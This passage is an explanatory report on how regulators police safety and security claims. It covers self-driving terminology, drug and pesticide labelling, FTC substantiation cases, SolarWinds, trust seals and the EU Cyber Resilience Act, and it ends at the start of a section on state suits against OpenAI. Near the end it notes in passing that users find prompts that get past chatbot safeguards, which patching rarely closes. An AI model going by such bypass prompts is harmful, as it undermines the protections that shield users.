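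In April 2025, China's industry ministry called in representatives of about 60 carmakers and suppliers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". A few weeks earlier, three students had died in a crash involving a Xiaomi electric car whose driver-assistance system had been on. Because the rule covered the whole industry, no company had to give up an appealing term while its rivals kept using it.

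European regulators had leverage because Tesla needed their approval to sell its more advanced system. The Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026 but emphasized that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving." Germany's transport minister called the name "somewhat misleading", TechRadar reported in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*. By October, Tesla's European websites called the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but the European change suggests that Tesla can sell the product under a plainer name.

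The UK has gone furthest. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can reserve words for vehicles that it has authorized as able to drive themselves safely and legally. After a consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2025), found strong support for the idea, ministers made regulations that reserve eight terms in Great Britain:

- "automated" and "automated driving"
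- "autonomous" and "autonomous driving"
- "drive autonomously"
- "drive itself"
- "driverless"
- "self-driving"

The regulations take effect on January 7, 2027. According to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, "automated" and "autonomous" can still describe a single feature, such as autonomous emergency braking, if the description does not suggest that the whole car drives itself. In July 2026, the firm still listed the start of Part 4 of the Act, which contains the offenses, as a future step.

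Section 78 makes it a crime to use a reserved term in marketing an unauthorized vehicle to drivers. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone was misled or likely to be. A company has a defense if it proves that it did not intend the term to suggest automation and that nobody could reasonably have understood it that way, or that it was addressing only people outside Great Britain and took care to limit its marketing to them. A business that neither makes nor supplies the vehicle, such as a magazine that prints the advertisement, also has a defense if another business wrote the wording and the magazine had no reason to suspect an offense. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. Directors who consented to the offense, or whose neglect led to it, are also guilty.

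"Autopilot" is not on the list, so it would fall under section 79, which covers any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorized vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The court must assume that an unauthorized vehicle cannot, so proving that its car drives well does not help a company. But under this section the company can escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the confusion. Tesla's manuals and on-screen warnings might count toward that defense.

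Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" would not make the name acceptable under section 78 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The name would still contain a reserved term, and the Act has no exception for a qualifying word in brackets. A carmaker that wants to advertise a self-driving car in Britain will first have to satisfy the government that the car can drive itself.

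## Restrictions on the word "safe": medicines and pesticides

Regulators controlled the word "safe" long before Britain reserved "self-driving" for authorized vehicles. An American drug company can't promote a new drug as safe while still testing it. British drug companies have agreed never to use the word without qualification, and pesticide makers may not put it on a US label at all.

### Safe for a stated use

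Almost every effective drug harms some of the people who take it, so the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker to show that a drug is safe under the conditions of use in its proposed labeling, rather than safe in general. The labeling specifies the disease, the dose and the patients who should not take the drug. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about terminally ill cancer patients who wanted access to the unapproved drug laetrile, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected benefit to the patient justifies the risk. By that standard, a chemotherapy drug that damages some patients' hearts can be safe as a cancer treatment but not as an acne treatment.

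This is close to the engineers' idea of tolerable risk, except that an identifiable body judges a drug after reviewing trials and approves a label that sets out its limits. A company that calls its approved drug "safe" and leaves out the labeled use is claiming more than the FDA decided.

### Claims before approval

A drug is "investigational" while a company is still testing it on people. Section 312.7 of the FDA's regulations, reproduced in LegalFix's *Promotion of investigational drugs*, bars the company and its researchers from claiming "in a promotional context" that such a drug is safe or effective for the use they are studying. eCFR's *Labeling of an investigational new drug* contains a similar rule for labels, and medical devices have one too.

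The rule applies even if the claim is true. If a company advertises its drug as safe in March and the FDA approves it in September, the March advertisement still broke the rule. The FTC, by contrast, has to show that a claim is likely to mislead people.

The rule allows scientific exchange, so a company can publish its trial results, including in the popular press. *Déjà Vu All Over Again*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, explains that the FDA lets a company accurately describe what happened in a study, but not conclude that the drug is "safe and effective" or that it "cured" people. "None of the 200 patients in our trial had a serious reaction" would probably be acceptable in a scientific report, while "our drug is safe" would not be. Winthrop's claim that its painkiller was not addictive was a similar conclusion.

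Executives' interviews count as well. The FDA sent one company a warning letter after its chief executive talked up an unapproved drug in a video interview that the company linked from its website, according to Mondaq's *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*. In 2026 it accused Alar Pharmaceuticals of making misleading safety and effectiveness claims about an experimental ketamine drug for depression, as the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in RAPS's *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug*. (An untitled letter is a less serious notice than a warning letter.)

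### Fair balance and "safer"

Approval lets a company advertise a drug, but section 202.1 of the regulations governs how. According to omb.report's *Prescription-drug advertisements*, an advertisement must strike a "fair balance" between the drug's effectiveness and its side effects. A company breaks this rule if it presents the benefits in greater scope, depth or detail than the risks, even if every sentence is accurate. The rule turns the general law on half-truths into a routine check, in which a reviewer compares how the advertisement presents benefits and risks.

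The FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) tightened the rule for television and radio by requiring advertisements to state the major risks clearly, conspicuously and neutrally. The FDA also applies its requirements to promotion that doesn't look like an advertisement. The gymnast Simone Biles, a paid spokesperson for Arcutis Biotherapeutics, talked on *Good Morning America* about using the company's skin drug Zoryve without mentioning its risks. The FDA sent the company a letter, according to RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*.

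Comparisons must meet a higher standard. Under the wording in LegalFix's *Prescription-drug advertisements*, a company may not represent or suggest that its drug is safer than another unless "substantial evidence" has demonstrated the difference, which generally means well-controlled clinical trials. Citeline's *US FDA’s ‘Incremental Step’ On Rx Ads* reports that the FDA objected to a slide deck for doctors that suggested the contraceptive Nextstellis was safer than other pills containing estrogen. A drug company must have evidence before it makes such a claim, whereas Uber's critics had to persuade a judge that "safer than a taxi" was a statement of fact before they could ask whether it was true.

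### Clearance is not an endorsement

Many medical devices reach the US market without full FDA approval. The maker notifies the agency and shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and the FDA then clears it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device."

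A company that describes a cleared device as "FDA approved" misbrands it. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), by the law firm Goodwin, describes warning letters to companies that did this. According to the firm, a company also commits misbranding if it cites its factory registration and product listing to imply approval. Registration shows only that the company filled in the forms. Similarly, US pesticide labels may not imply that a federal agency recommends or endorses the product.

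FDA approval of a device rests on evidence that the device itself is safe and effective for its use, while clearance rests mostly on its resemblance to an older device. Buyers can't be expected to know this, and "FDA" in large letters on a box gives them much the same impression either way.

The rule would be useful for AI if a government body tested a model without deciding whether it was safe. A developer could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model, and many readers would assume the model had passed.

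### The British code

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) publishes a code of practice for prescription medicines. Under clause 6.4 of the current edition (ABPI, 2024), companies may not state that a product has no adverse reactions, toxic hazards or risks of addiction, or use the word "safe" without qualification.

The code also bars "demonstrated safety" and "proven safety". If a published paper calls a medicine "safe and effective", a company can't quote those words alone, even if they accurately reflect the researcher's opinion. The company generally can't put the qualification in a footnote either, because each claim has to be accurate on its own. The ABPI says the rules are this strict because medicines are special, so information about them has to meet higher standards than ordinary advertising.

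In May 2024 a member of the public complained about the women's health company Theramex, which said on its LinkedIn page that it provided "innovative, effective and safe solutions". The page did not name a drug. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which enforces the code, decided the complaint in *CASE AUTH/3911/5/24*. Its panel held that the rule on "safe" applies beyond promotional material, so it covered the company's description of itself. The panel found a breach because the word was unqualified, and found the statement misleading because "safe solutions" implied that there were no safety considerations. Theramex called the wording an oversight and deleted it within a week of the complaint.

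GSK said in a February 2022 press release that a Covid vaccine it was developing with Sanofi was "well-tolerated in younger and older adults with no safety concerns." It argued that the code's rules on claims were meant for medicines that doctors could prescribe, while this release told investors about an unlicensed product. In *CASE/0272/08/24*, the PMCPA's appeal board disagreed because the rules on claims are part of the code's general requirements. It upheld the finding of a breach because GSK had given no context, qualification or balance for "no safety concerns".

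The board also objected to the release's claim of "100% efficacy" against severe disease. After the first dose, there were no severe cases in the treated group and ten in the comparison group. After the second, there were none and four. The board thought these numbers too small to support firm conclusions. An AI company that reports zero failures in a short test could face the same objection.

The rule does not cover every use of the word. The PMCPA's *Clause 6 Information, Claims, Comparisons and Disparagement* lists nine cases under clause 6.4 of the 2021 edition, and the PMCPA found a breach in three. In one of the others, a complainant objected to "safe" in the information sheet and consent form for a Moderna vaccine trial, and the PMCPA ruled that those documents fell outside the code.

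The code's main weakness is that it isn't law. Following it is a condition of ABPI membership, and most non-members also agree to follow it, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *ABPI Code 2024 & the PMCPA Constitution and Procedure*. Theramex later left the scheme after the PMCPA twice found, in cases about other conduct, that it had brought discredit on the industry. Fierce Pharma's *Theramex exits self-regulatory body after ‘systemic’ compliance failures* reports that the company left before the appeal board could consider further sanctions. The government's medicines regulator still oversees Theramex, but a company that dislikes the PMCPA's rulings can leave the scheme.

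### Europe's rule on the message

Article 90 of EU Directive 2001/83/EC, which member states write into national law, restricts how medicines are advertised to the general public. In practice it covers non-prescription medicines, because the directive forbids advertising prescription drugs to the public. An advertisement may not suggest that a medicine's effects are guaranteed, that it has no adverse reactions, that it works as well as or better than another treatment, or that it is safe because it is natural.

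Article 90 bans particular messages rather than a word, much as section 911 does for tobacco, so an advertiser can't avoid the ban by using a synonym for "safe". The British code's word rule is easier to apply, because anyone can search a web page for "safe" and see whether a qualification follows, while deciding what an advertisement suggests takes interpretation. The British code also bans claims that mislead by implication.

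### Why pesticides can't be "safe when used as directed"

The US rule for pesticide labels is stricter than the British code. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides before companies can sell them. Section 156.10 of its regulations, reproduced by J. J. Keller, treats safety claims such as "safe", "harmless" and "nontoxic to humans and pets" as false or misleading "with or without such a qualifying phrase as 'when used as directed'". It also bars non-numerical safety comparisons and claims such as "contains all natural ingredients".

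EPA's *Label Review Training* includes a mock label for a product called "pure earth" and marks its slogan, "The Safe & Natural Way to Sanitize & Clean", as unacceptable. The training's list of words that are always misleading safety claims includes "trusted". A maker whose product comes in a child-resistant package can write "In child-resistant packaging" on the label, but EPA does not let it make any further safety claim on that basis.

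The stricter rule for pesticides is better explained by the effect of the word "safe" on readers than by a lack of review, since the EPA weighs a pesticide's risks against its benefits before registering it. A pesticide's directions and warnings are much of what protects people from it. The qualification in "safe when used as directed" can't repair the claim, because the claim is true only if the buyer follows the directions, and the word "safe" gives the buyer a reason not to read them. The federal rule on hazardous household products, in CustomsMobile's *Deceptive use of disclaimers*, reflects the same concern. If a maker puts "Harmless" or "Safe around pets" on a toxic substance, the law treats the required warnings as negated, even if they are printed in full beside it.

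Prescription medicine advertisements and pesticide labels also have different readers. In Britain, companies can promote prescription medicines only to health professionals and others involved in choosing them. A doctor can understand "safe in adults with normal kidney function" and test the patient for that. A person buying ant spray doesn't have a doctor's training, and some of the people at risk, such as small children, will never read the label.

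Letting companies make well-supported, qualified safety statements to doctors can also prevent harm, because a doctor who overestimates a medicine's risks may leave a patient untreated. By contrast, someone who overestimates the risks of ant spray will probably just wear gloves. The pesticide rule disadvantages companies with milder products, which can't tell shoppers in plain words that theirs are less toxic. That must weaken the incentive to develop them.

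### OxyContin and Vioxx

Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin releases an opioid slowly. The label that the FDA approved in 1995 included a statement that this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had done no clinical studies to support this. Its sales staff went further and told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. The FDA had the statement removed from the label in 2001.

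In May 2007 Purdue's affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, a felony. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding, which does not require proof that they knew of the false claims. Together, the company and the executives agreed to pay about $634.5 million, less than OxyContin's revenue in 2000 alone, which was over $1 billion. Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to further federal felonies in November 2020.

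Prior review therefore did not keep a poorly supported safety claim off the market, and it gave Purdue's staff an official sentence to build on. But the same system simplified the prosecution. Because Purdue's claims about addiction went beyond its evidence, prosecutors did not have to prove how many patients became addicted because of them.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how a safety judgment can go out of date. The FDA approved it in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000, those taking Vioxx had heart attacks about four times as often as those taking naproxen, an older drug (0.4% versus 0.1%). Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, which would mean that Vioxx did no harm. In May 2001 it issued a press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx".

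That September the FDA sent Merck a warning letter that called the claim "simply incomprehensible" given the trial's results. The FDA noted that the naproxen explanation lacked substantial evidence and that Vioxx might instead be causing clots. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. The company agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits, and in 2011 to pay another $950 million to resolve federal criminal and civil cases. In the criminal case, Merck admitted promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use. The civil settlement covered allegations that it had made misleading statements about the drug's effects on the heart.

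So a strict rule about the word "safe" did not prevent either disaster, but it let the FDA object to Merck's press release three years before the company withdrew Vioxx. At that point, a plaintiff would have struggled to prove that the drug had caused any particular heart attack.

### The advertising campaign of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FDA announced a campaign against misleading drug advertising. It said it was sending thousands of letters telling companies to remove misleading advertisements, and about 100 cease-and-desist letters over specific ones. Enforcement continued into 2026. Sanofi and Viatris received letters over emails and a television advertisement, according to RAPS's *FDA issues untitled letters to Sanofi and Viatris for false advertising*. The agency also sent warning letters to more than two dozen telehealth companies that marketed unauthorized, pharmacy-made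 versions of popular weight-loss drugs, according to RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations*. Three lawyers who reviewed the year's letters on consumer advertising concluded in Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* that the agency was paying more attention to an advertisement's overall impression.

These numbers measure FDA activity and don't show whether patients now understand the risks better. Many of the letters, such as those to the telehealth companies, concern problems other than the word "safe".

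The FDA also wants to end "adequate provision", which lets a television advertisement state a drug's major risks and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. Experts told RAPS that this could amount to a ban on television drug advertisements, because a company would have to buy enough airtime to read out the full safety profile, and that many viewers would find the result hard to follow. Public Citizen, a consumer group, petitioned the FDA in July 2026 to ban all direct-to-consumer advertising of prescription drugs, arguing that better rules or stricter enforcement can't adequately address the harms, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*.

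### What general-purpose AI lacks

Drug law judges safety for a defined use, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have. Software that reads mammograms does, so the FDA can treat it as a medical device and judge it for that purpose. People ask ChatGPT about medication, tax returns and their marriages. A developer could publish a list of uses it has tested and claim safety only for those, much as a drug manufacturer generally may not promote uses that are not on the label, even though doctors may prescribe the drug for them. But companies sell general-purpose AI as useful for nearly anything, so most of what users do with it would fall outside the list.

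AI models could be tested in trials, but the results would be less informative than those of drug trials. A drug stays the same after approval, while a developer may replace its model every few months, and a trial of the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Rare harms are also hard to rule out. If a trial follows 3,000 people and none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000 (statisticians estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of people). For a chatbot with 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people. Drug trials have the same limitation, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval, but few drugs reach so many people so quickly.

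No US agency approves general-purpose models as safe for a stated use, so a rule copied from section 312.7 would indefinitely bar developers from promoting their models as safe. Such a rule would also invite a First Amendment challenge. Arnall Golden Gregory considers the FDA's power to stop promotion before approval legally secure, unlike its power over unapproved uses of approved drugs, but that power depends on a system in which companies can eventually win approval to make the claim.

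The pesticide rule would be easier to copy because a regulator can enforce it without trials, but it protects a label full of mandatory directions and warnings, and chatbots have no standard label. The British rule, Clause 6.4, would be the simplest to administer. It applied to GSK's vaccine before the vaccine was licensed, and to Theramex's LinkedIn page even though the page named no product. AI developers could adopt the same rule now, and a panel could enforce it by checking whether the word "safe" comes with a qualification.

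## Evidence required before the claim: security products

No US agency approves a padlock, a router or a video-calling service as secure before it goes on sale, just as none approves a chatbot as safe. The FTC still polices security claims, largely by asking what evidence, known legally as substantiation, the seller had when it made them.

Security claims are the closest parallel to safety claims about AI. No product resists every attack, and attackers change their methods once a defense works. A chatbot's safeguards have the same weakness, because some users look for ways around them. Buyers also rarely notice a security failure, because a router that leaks passwords, for example, still works normally.

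### A sunburn remedy and the burden of proof

Around 1970 Pfizer advertised that its sunburn remedy Un-Burn "anesthetizes nerves" in the skin. The FTC's complaint charged that the advertisements falsely implied that Pfizer had well-controlled scientific studies to support them. It did not challenge the truth of the claim itself, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*.

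In its 1972 decision, the Commission adopted a broader theory instead. An advertiser breaks Section 5 if it lacks a reasonable basis for a product claim when it runs the advertisement. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, this holds even if the claim is true. The Commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but it has applied the rule ever since.

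The reasoning was partly economic. A manufacturer can test its product once, while thousands of customers would each have to test it themselves. Cas Hobbs, an FTC lawyer who helped draft the opinion, later wrote that it made a major and lasting shift in the burden of proof in false advertising cases.

The FTC (1984) gave a second justification in a policy statement on substantiation. An objective claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it, and people would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. Suppose a company advertises that its lock resists bolt cutters without ever having tested this, and the lock turns out to resist them. The advertisement still falsely implies that the company had evidence for its claim.

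Proof obtained after an advertisement runs doesn't undo the violation. The FTC may still consider it when deciding whether to sue, how broad an order to write, or whether gaps in the original evidence mattered. The rule covers only objective claims, so a seller can still argue that its words were puffery.

### How much evidence is enough

If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, such as "tests prove", the seller needs at least that much. Otherwise the FTC weighs six factors:

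- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

If a password manager's maker advertises that nobody else can read a customer's stored passwords, the FTC would probably expect strong evidence, because buyers can't check the claim and could lose their savings if it is false. Testing costs little by comparison. Security experts would expect at least a review of the design and code, plus an attempt by outsiders to break in, repeated after major changes. But truthful claims steer people toward better products, which is a reason not to demand so much evidence that honest companies don't make them.

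Claims about the same subject can require different amounts of evidence depending on their wording. The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Bristol-Myers Company, et al* (1983) required the maker of Bufferin and Excedrin to have two well-controlled clinical tests before advertising that its painkillers were proven safer than others. It required only a reasonable basis for claiming that they were free of side effects.

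The pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful spent more than $35 million on medical research. Its cautiously worded advertisements cited studies suggesting that the juice helped with heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. One heart study compared ten patients who drank the juice for a year with nine others. POM kept citing it without mentioning the contrary findings of two larger, later studies.

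In *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the company pointed out that it had called some of its studies "promising", "initial" or "preliminary". The D.C. Circuit upheld the FTC's view that these adjectives did not neutralize the advertisements' otherwise glowing descriptions of the results, and that "promising" even put a positive spin on the research. The Commission said that a plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed its decision.

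The court also accepted that POM needed at least one randomized, controlled trial before claiming that its products treat or prevent a disease, though claims about general health benefits could rest on less evidence. It rejected the FTC's blanket requirement of two trials because the agency had not justified such a broad restriction on speech under the First Amendment.

Security has no equivalent of the randomized trial. A clinical trial works because future patients will resemble the ones in the trial, so if 3,000 patients have no serious reaction, doctors can estimate the risk to the next 3,000. But if a lock survives 3,000 attempts, a thief will look for a method that nobody tried, and will tell other thieves if it works. Tests can therefore support a claim like "independent testers could not open this lock in 30 minutes with hand tools", but no number of tests could support "unbreakable".

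### Five security companies

The FTC has brought cases over several types of security claim. All five companies below settled, so the agency's allegations remain mostly untested.

A guarantee is a promise about what a company will do if its service fails, but it is no evidence of how often the service fails. LifeLock charged about $10 a month to protect customers from identity theft and promised to keep it from ever happening to them, "Guaranteed." Its chief executive, Todd Davis, published his real Social Security number in advertisements to show his confidence in the service, and someone used it to take out a $500 loan. According to the FTC, the fraud alerts LifeLock placed on credit files protected against only some kinds of identity theft and did nothing about the misuse of existing accounts, the most common kind.

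LifeLock settled with the FTC and 35 state attorneys general in 2010. In 2015 the FTC alleged in court that LifeLock had violated the resulting order by failing to maintain the required security program and by falsely claiming to protect customers' data as well as a financial institution would. LifeLock settled again for $100 million, more than eight times the amount of the first settlement.

The Canadian company Tapplock sold padlocks that open with a fingerprint or a phone, and advertised them as secure and their design as "unbreakable". Researchers found that they could open one within seconds by unscrewing the back panel. They also found software flaws that exposed users' personal information and let a stranger unlock nearby locks. The FTC alleged in 2020 that Tapplock had not taken reasonable steps, such as testing for vulnerabilities, before making its claims.

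Zoom told customers that it protected video meetings with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants hold the keys to decode them. The FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and that its encryption was weaker than advertised. The agency didn't need to show that anyone at Zoom had listened in, because "end-to-end" has a technical meaning and an engineer could compare the claim with the design and find it false. Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2020 settlement, partly because Zoom's customers received no compensation.

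D-Link advertised its routers in general terms, as easy to secure and as having "advanced network security". The FTC sued in 2017, alleging that the company had left well-known flaws in its products, including a built-in camera login with "guest" as both username and password. Judge James Donato dismissed three of the six counts. The FTC had argued that D-Link's weak security was itself unfair to consumers, but it had not identified anyone whose information a hacker had taken. Some of the deception counts survived, because a company can mislead buyers about a flaw that no one has exploited yet. D-Link settled in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing.

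GoDaddy, which hosts websites for millions of small businesses, advertised that it was committed to security and carefully monitored for threats. The FTC alleged that since 2018 the company had neglected basic measures, such as keeping track of its equipment, installing software updates and watching for intrusions. Attackers broke into its hosting service several times between 2019 and 2022. The word "secure" is vague enough for a puffery defense, but GoDaddy also made claims about its practices that investigators could check.

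The orders varied more than the claims did:

| Company | Main terms |
|---|---|
| LifeLock (2010) | $12 million; no more false claims about its protection; a security program, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years |
| LifeLock (2015) | $100 million, most of it for customers; continued security and record-keeping duties |
| D-Link (2019) | A software security program with testing before release, automatic updates and a way for researchers to report flaws; outside assessments every two years for 10 years |
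| Tapplock (2020) | A security program, with an outside assessment every two years; no false claims about security or privacy |
| Zoom (2020) | A security program, including a review of software updates for flaws; outside assessments every two years; no false claims about security or privacy |
| GoDaddy (2025) | A security program, with an outside assessment every two years; no false claims about security or about compliance with privacy and security schemes |

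The FTC mostly tried to improve the practices behind the claim. None of the orders banned the word "secure" outright, whereas the EPA bans "safe" on pesticide labels. In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce an order that told a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security program, because the judges thought it too vague for any court to decide whether the company had obeyed it. The FTC responded by listing particular safeguards in later orders, such as testing for vulnerabilities each year.

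D-Link, Tapplock, Zoom and GoDaddy paid the FTC nothing, which supports the two Zoom dissenters' worry that a first security claim made without evidence costs a company little. A startup could reasonably calculate that the extra sales from "unbreakable" are worth more than the cost of an assessor every two years.

### SolarWinds and its Security Statement

Security claims can also mislead investors, and those cases follow different rules. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, which organizations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion's updates. About 18,000 customers installed them, and the hackers used this access to break into US government agencies and large companies. SolarWinds disclosed the attack that December, and its share price fell about 25% in two days.

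In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its head of information security. The case centered on a "Security Statement" the company had published on its website for customers. According to the statement, SolarWinds followed a recognized cybersecurity framework, developed its software securely, monitored its network, enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required.

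The SEC alleged that people inside the company knew otherwise. Brown had warned in an internal presentation that the state of security left critical assets "very vulnerable". The agency also alleged that SolarWinds gave administrator rights to many employees who did not need them, and that the password "solarwinds123" had been public online.

In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement go forward. He held that the allegations about passwords and access controls were enough on their own to support them. SolarWinds had written the page for customers, but anyone could read it, and an investor could consider it alongside the company's financial filings. Security also mattered to investors because SolarWinds sold its software to organizations that worried about security.

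Engelmayer treated the company's other promotional statements as puffery, too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In press releases, blog posts and podcasts, SolarWinds and Brown had said, for example, that the company "places a premium on the security of its products". He also rejected claims that SolarWinds had described its risks inadequately before the attack and had misled investors in its first reports about the attack. He thought the claims about those reports depended too much on hindsight.

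The detailed page created the legal risk and the enthusiastic podcasts did not, much as "safest ride on the road" was easier for Uber to defend than "safer than a taxi". Companies should still publish more than vague assurances, because customers need detail to compare suppliers and Engelmayer's ruling penalizes only false detail. The people who know the actual password policy should review such a page before it goes up, and again if the company stops following the policy.

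In July 2025 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. But on November 20, before any trial, the SEC dropped the whole case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case." The agreement to dismiss did not explain what had changed, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

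The dismissal doesn't erase Engelmayer's ruling, but other judges don't have to follow it, and no court ever decided whether the SEC's allegations were true. Private investors can use his reasoning even if the SEC loses interest. SolarWinds had already paid $26 million to settle a shareholder suit over similar statements.

The SEC also had a heavier burden than the FTC would have had, because it alleged fraud and had to show that the defendants knew the statement was false or were reckless about it. The FTC could simply have asked what evidence SolarWinds had when it published the statement.

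### Seals and who asks for them

A buyer who can't judge a website's security may look for a seal from someone who can. The seal is then a safety claim by both the company that issues it and the company that displays it.

ControlScan sold website seals with labels such as "Verified Secure" and "Privacy Protected". Some carried the current date, which suggested the site had been checked that day. The FTC alleged in 2010 that ControlScan had verified little or nothing before issuing several of the seals, and that it reviewed sites no more than once a week. ControlScan accepted a $750,000 judgment, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay, and its founder gave up $102,000. The order barred the company from misrepresenting its checks.

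TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals to websites, publicly claimed to recheck every certified site each year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped these annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process. The FTC's order also required it to report to the agency on its work certifying children's websites.

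Researchers had doubted TRUSTe's seals long before then. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe-certified sites with the others on a major internet provider's list of more than 500,000 popular websites. He judged them using SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots visited websites to check for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

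Edelman (2006) attributed this to adverse selection. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because shoppers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot and so has more reason to apply. A strict certifier would turn dubious sites away, but Edelman noted that certifiers earn a fee for each seal they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

Certified sites might be more complicated, with more downloads and sign-up forms that could go wrong, but the difference remained when the published version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared only "complex" commercial sites. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter rules, did better.

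TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed, and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both sets of figures could be right. Suppose 1,000 sites apply and TRUSTe rejects 120, all of them untrustworthy. If 5.4% of the remaining 880 are also untrustworthy, then about 168 applicants, or 17%, were untrustworthy. TRUSTe would have removed most of them, but so many had applied that the certified group would still be worse than the average site.

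TRUSTe also fairly pointed out that it didn't certify everything SiteAdvisor measured. Its program covered whether sites told people how they used personal information and gave them a choice. A site could honestly disclose that it would send a lot of junk mail and then do so. But few shoppers would have taken the seal to mean only that a site described its practices accurately, including the bad ones, so they may have misunderstood it.

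The study's result depends on ratings from SiteAdvisor, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. The study doesn't show that a seal makes a site worse. Most certified sites were fine, but shoppers in 2006 should have been slightly more suspicious of a site with the seal than of one without it.

Under the FTC's 1984 policy, an endorsement from a self-regulatory group does not automatically protect a company. In the second LifeLock case, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented partly because outside assessors had certified that LifeLock met the payment card industry's security standard. The majority answered that certification alone does not prove that a company's security is reasonable. It can still be useful evidence if the assessor examined what the company is advertising.

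### "Without known exploitable vulnerabilities"

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, sets a security standard that companies can meet. It covers most connected products, from routers to phone apps, and requires them to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions. Most of the Act's obligations apply from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using since September 2026.

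The word "known" makes this attainable. A company can search its router for flaws, fix the ones that matter and keep a record, even though it can't show that the router has none. Similarly, Firestone could have promised to sell no tires that had failed inspection, though it could not have promised a batch free of defects.

A rule that covered only known vulnerabilities would reward a company for not looking for them, so the Act also requires manufacturers to test their products regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for receiving reports from outsiders. For most products the manufacturer judges its own compliance, so some of the problem Edelman found with seals remains, though fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

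The requirement governs products rather than advertisements, but its wording would make a good qualified claim. "We have fixed every exploitable vulnerability we knew of on the release date" covers only known vulnerabilities as of a specific date, and the company can support it with its own records. The claim is modest, since it would still be true of a product with many undiscovered flaws.

An AI developer would struggle to claim even that much about a chatbot. Developers often know of prompts that still get past a model's safeguards. A programmer can usually fix a known flaw in a router by changing a few lines of code, but training a model to refuse one version of a prompt may leave others working. A developer that borrowed the EU's wording would have to delay releasing its models or define "exploitable" narrowly enough to exclude those prompts.

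## Claims that an AI system is safe

By late October 2026, ten US states had sued OpenAI over how it presented ChatGPT's safety. Florida sued in June, eight states filed separate suits on October 14, and Texas followed on October 23. As far as public reporting shows, no court has yet decided whether any of OpenAI's statements was deceptive.

### The statements Florida attacks

The Florida Attorney General's complaint contains ten counts, four of which allege violations of the state's consumer protection law. The rest are mostly ordinary injury claims, such as negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Many of the allegations concern the product itself, for example that the free version does nothing to check a user's age.

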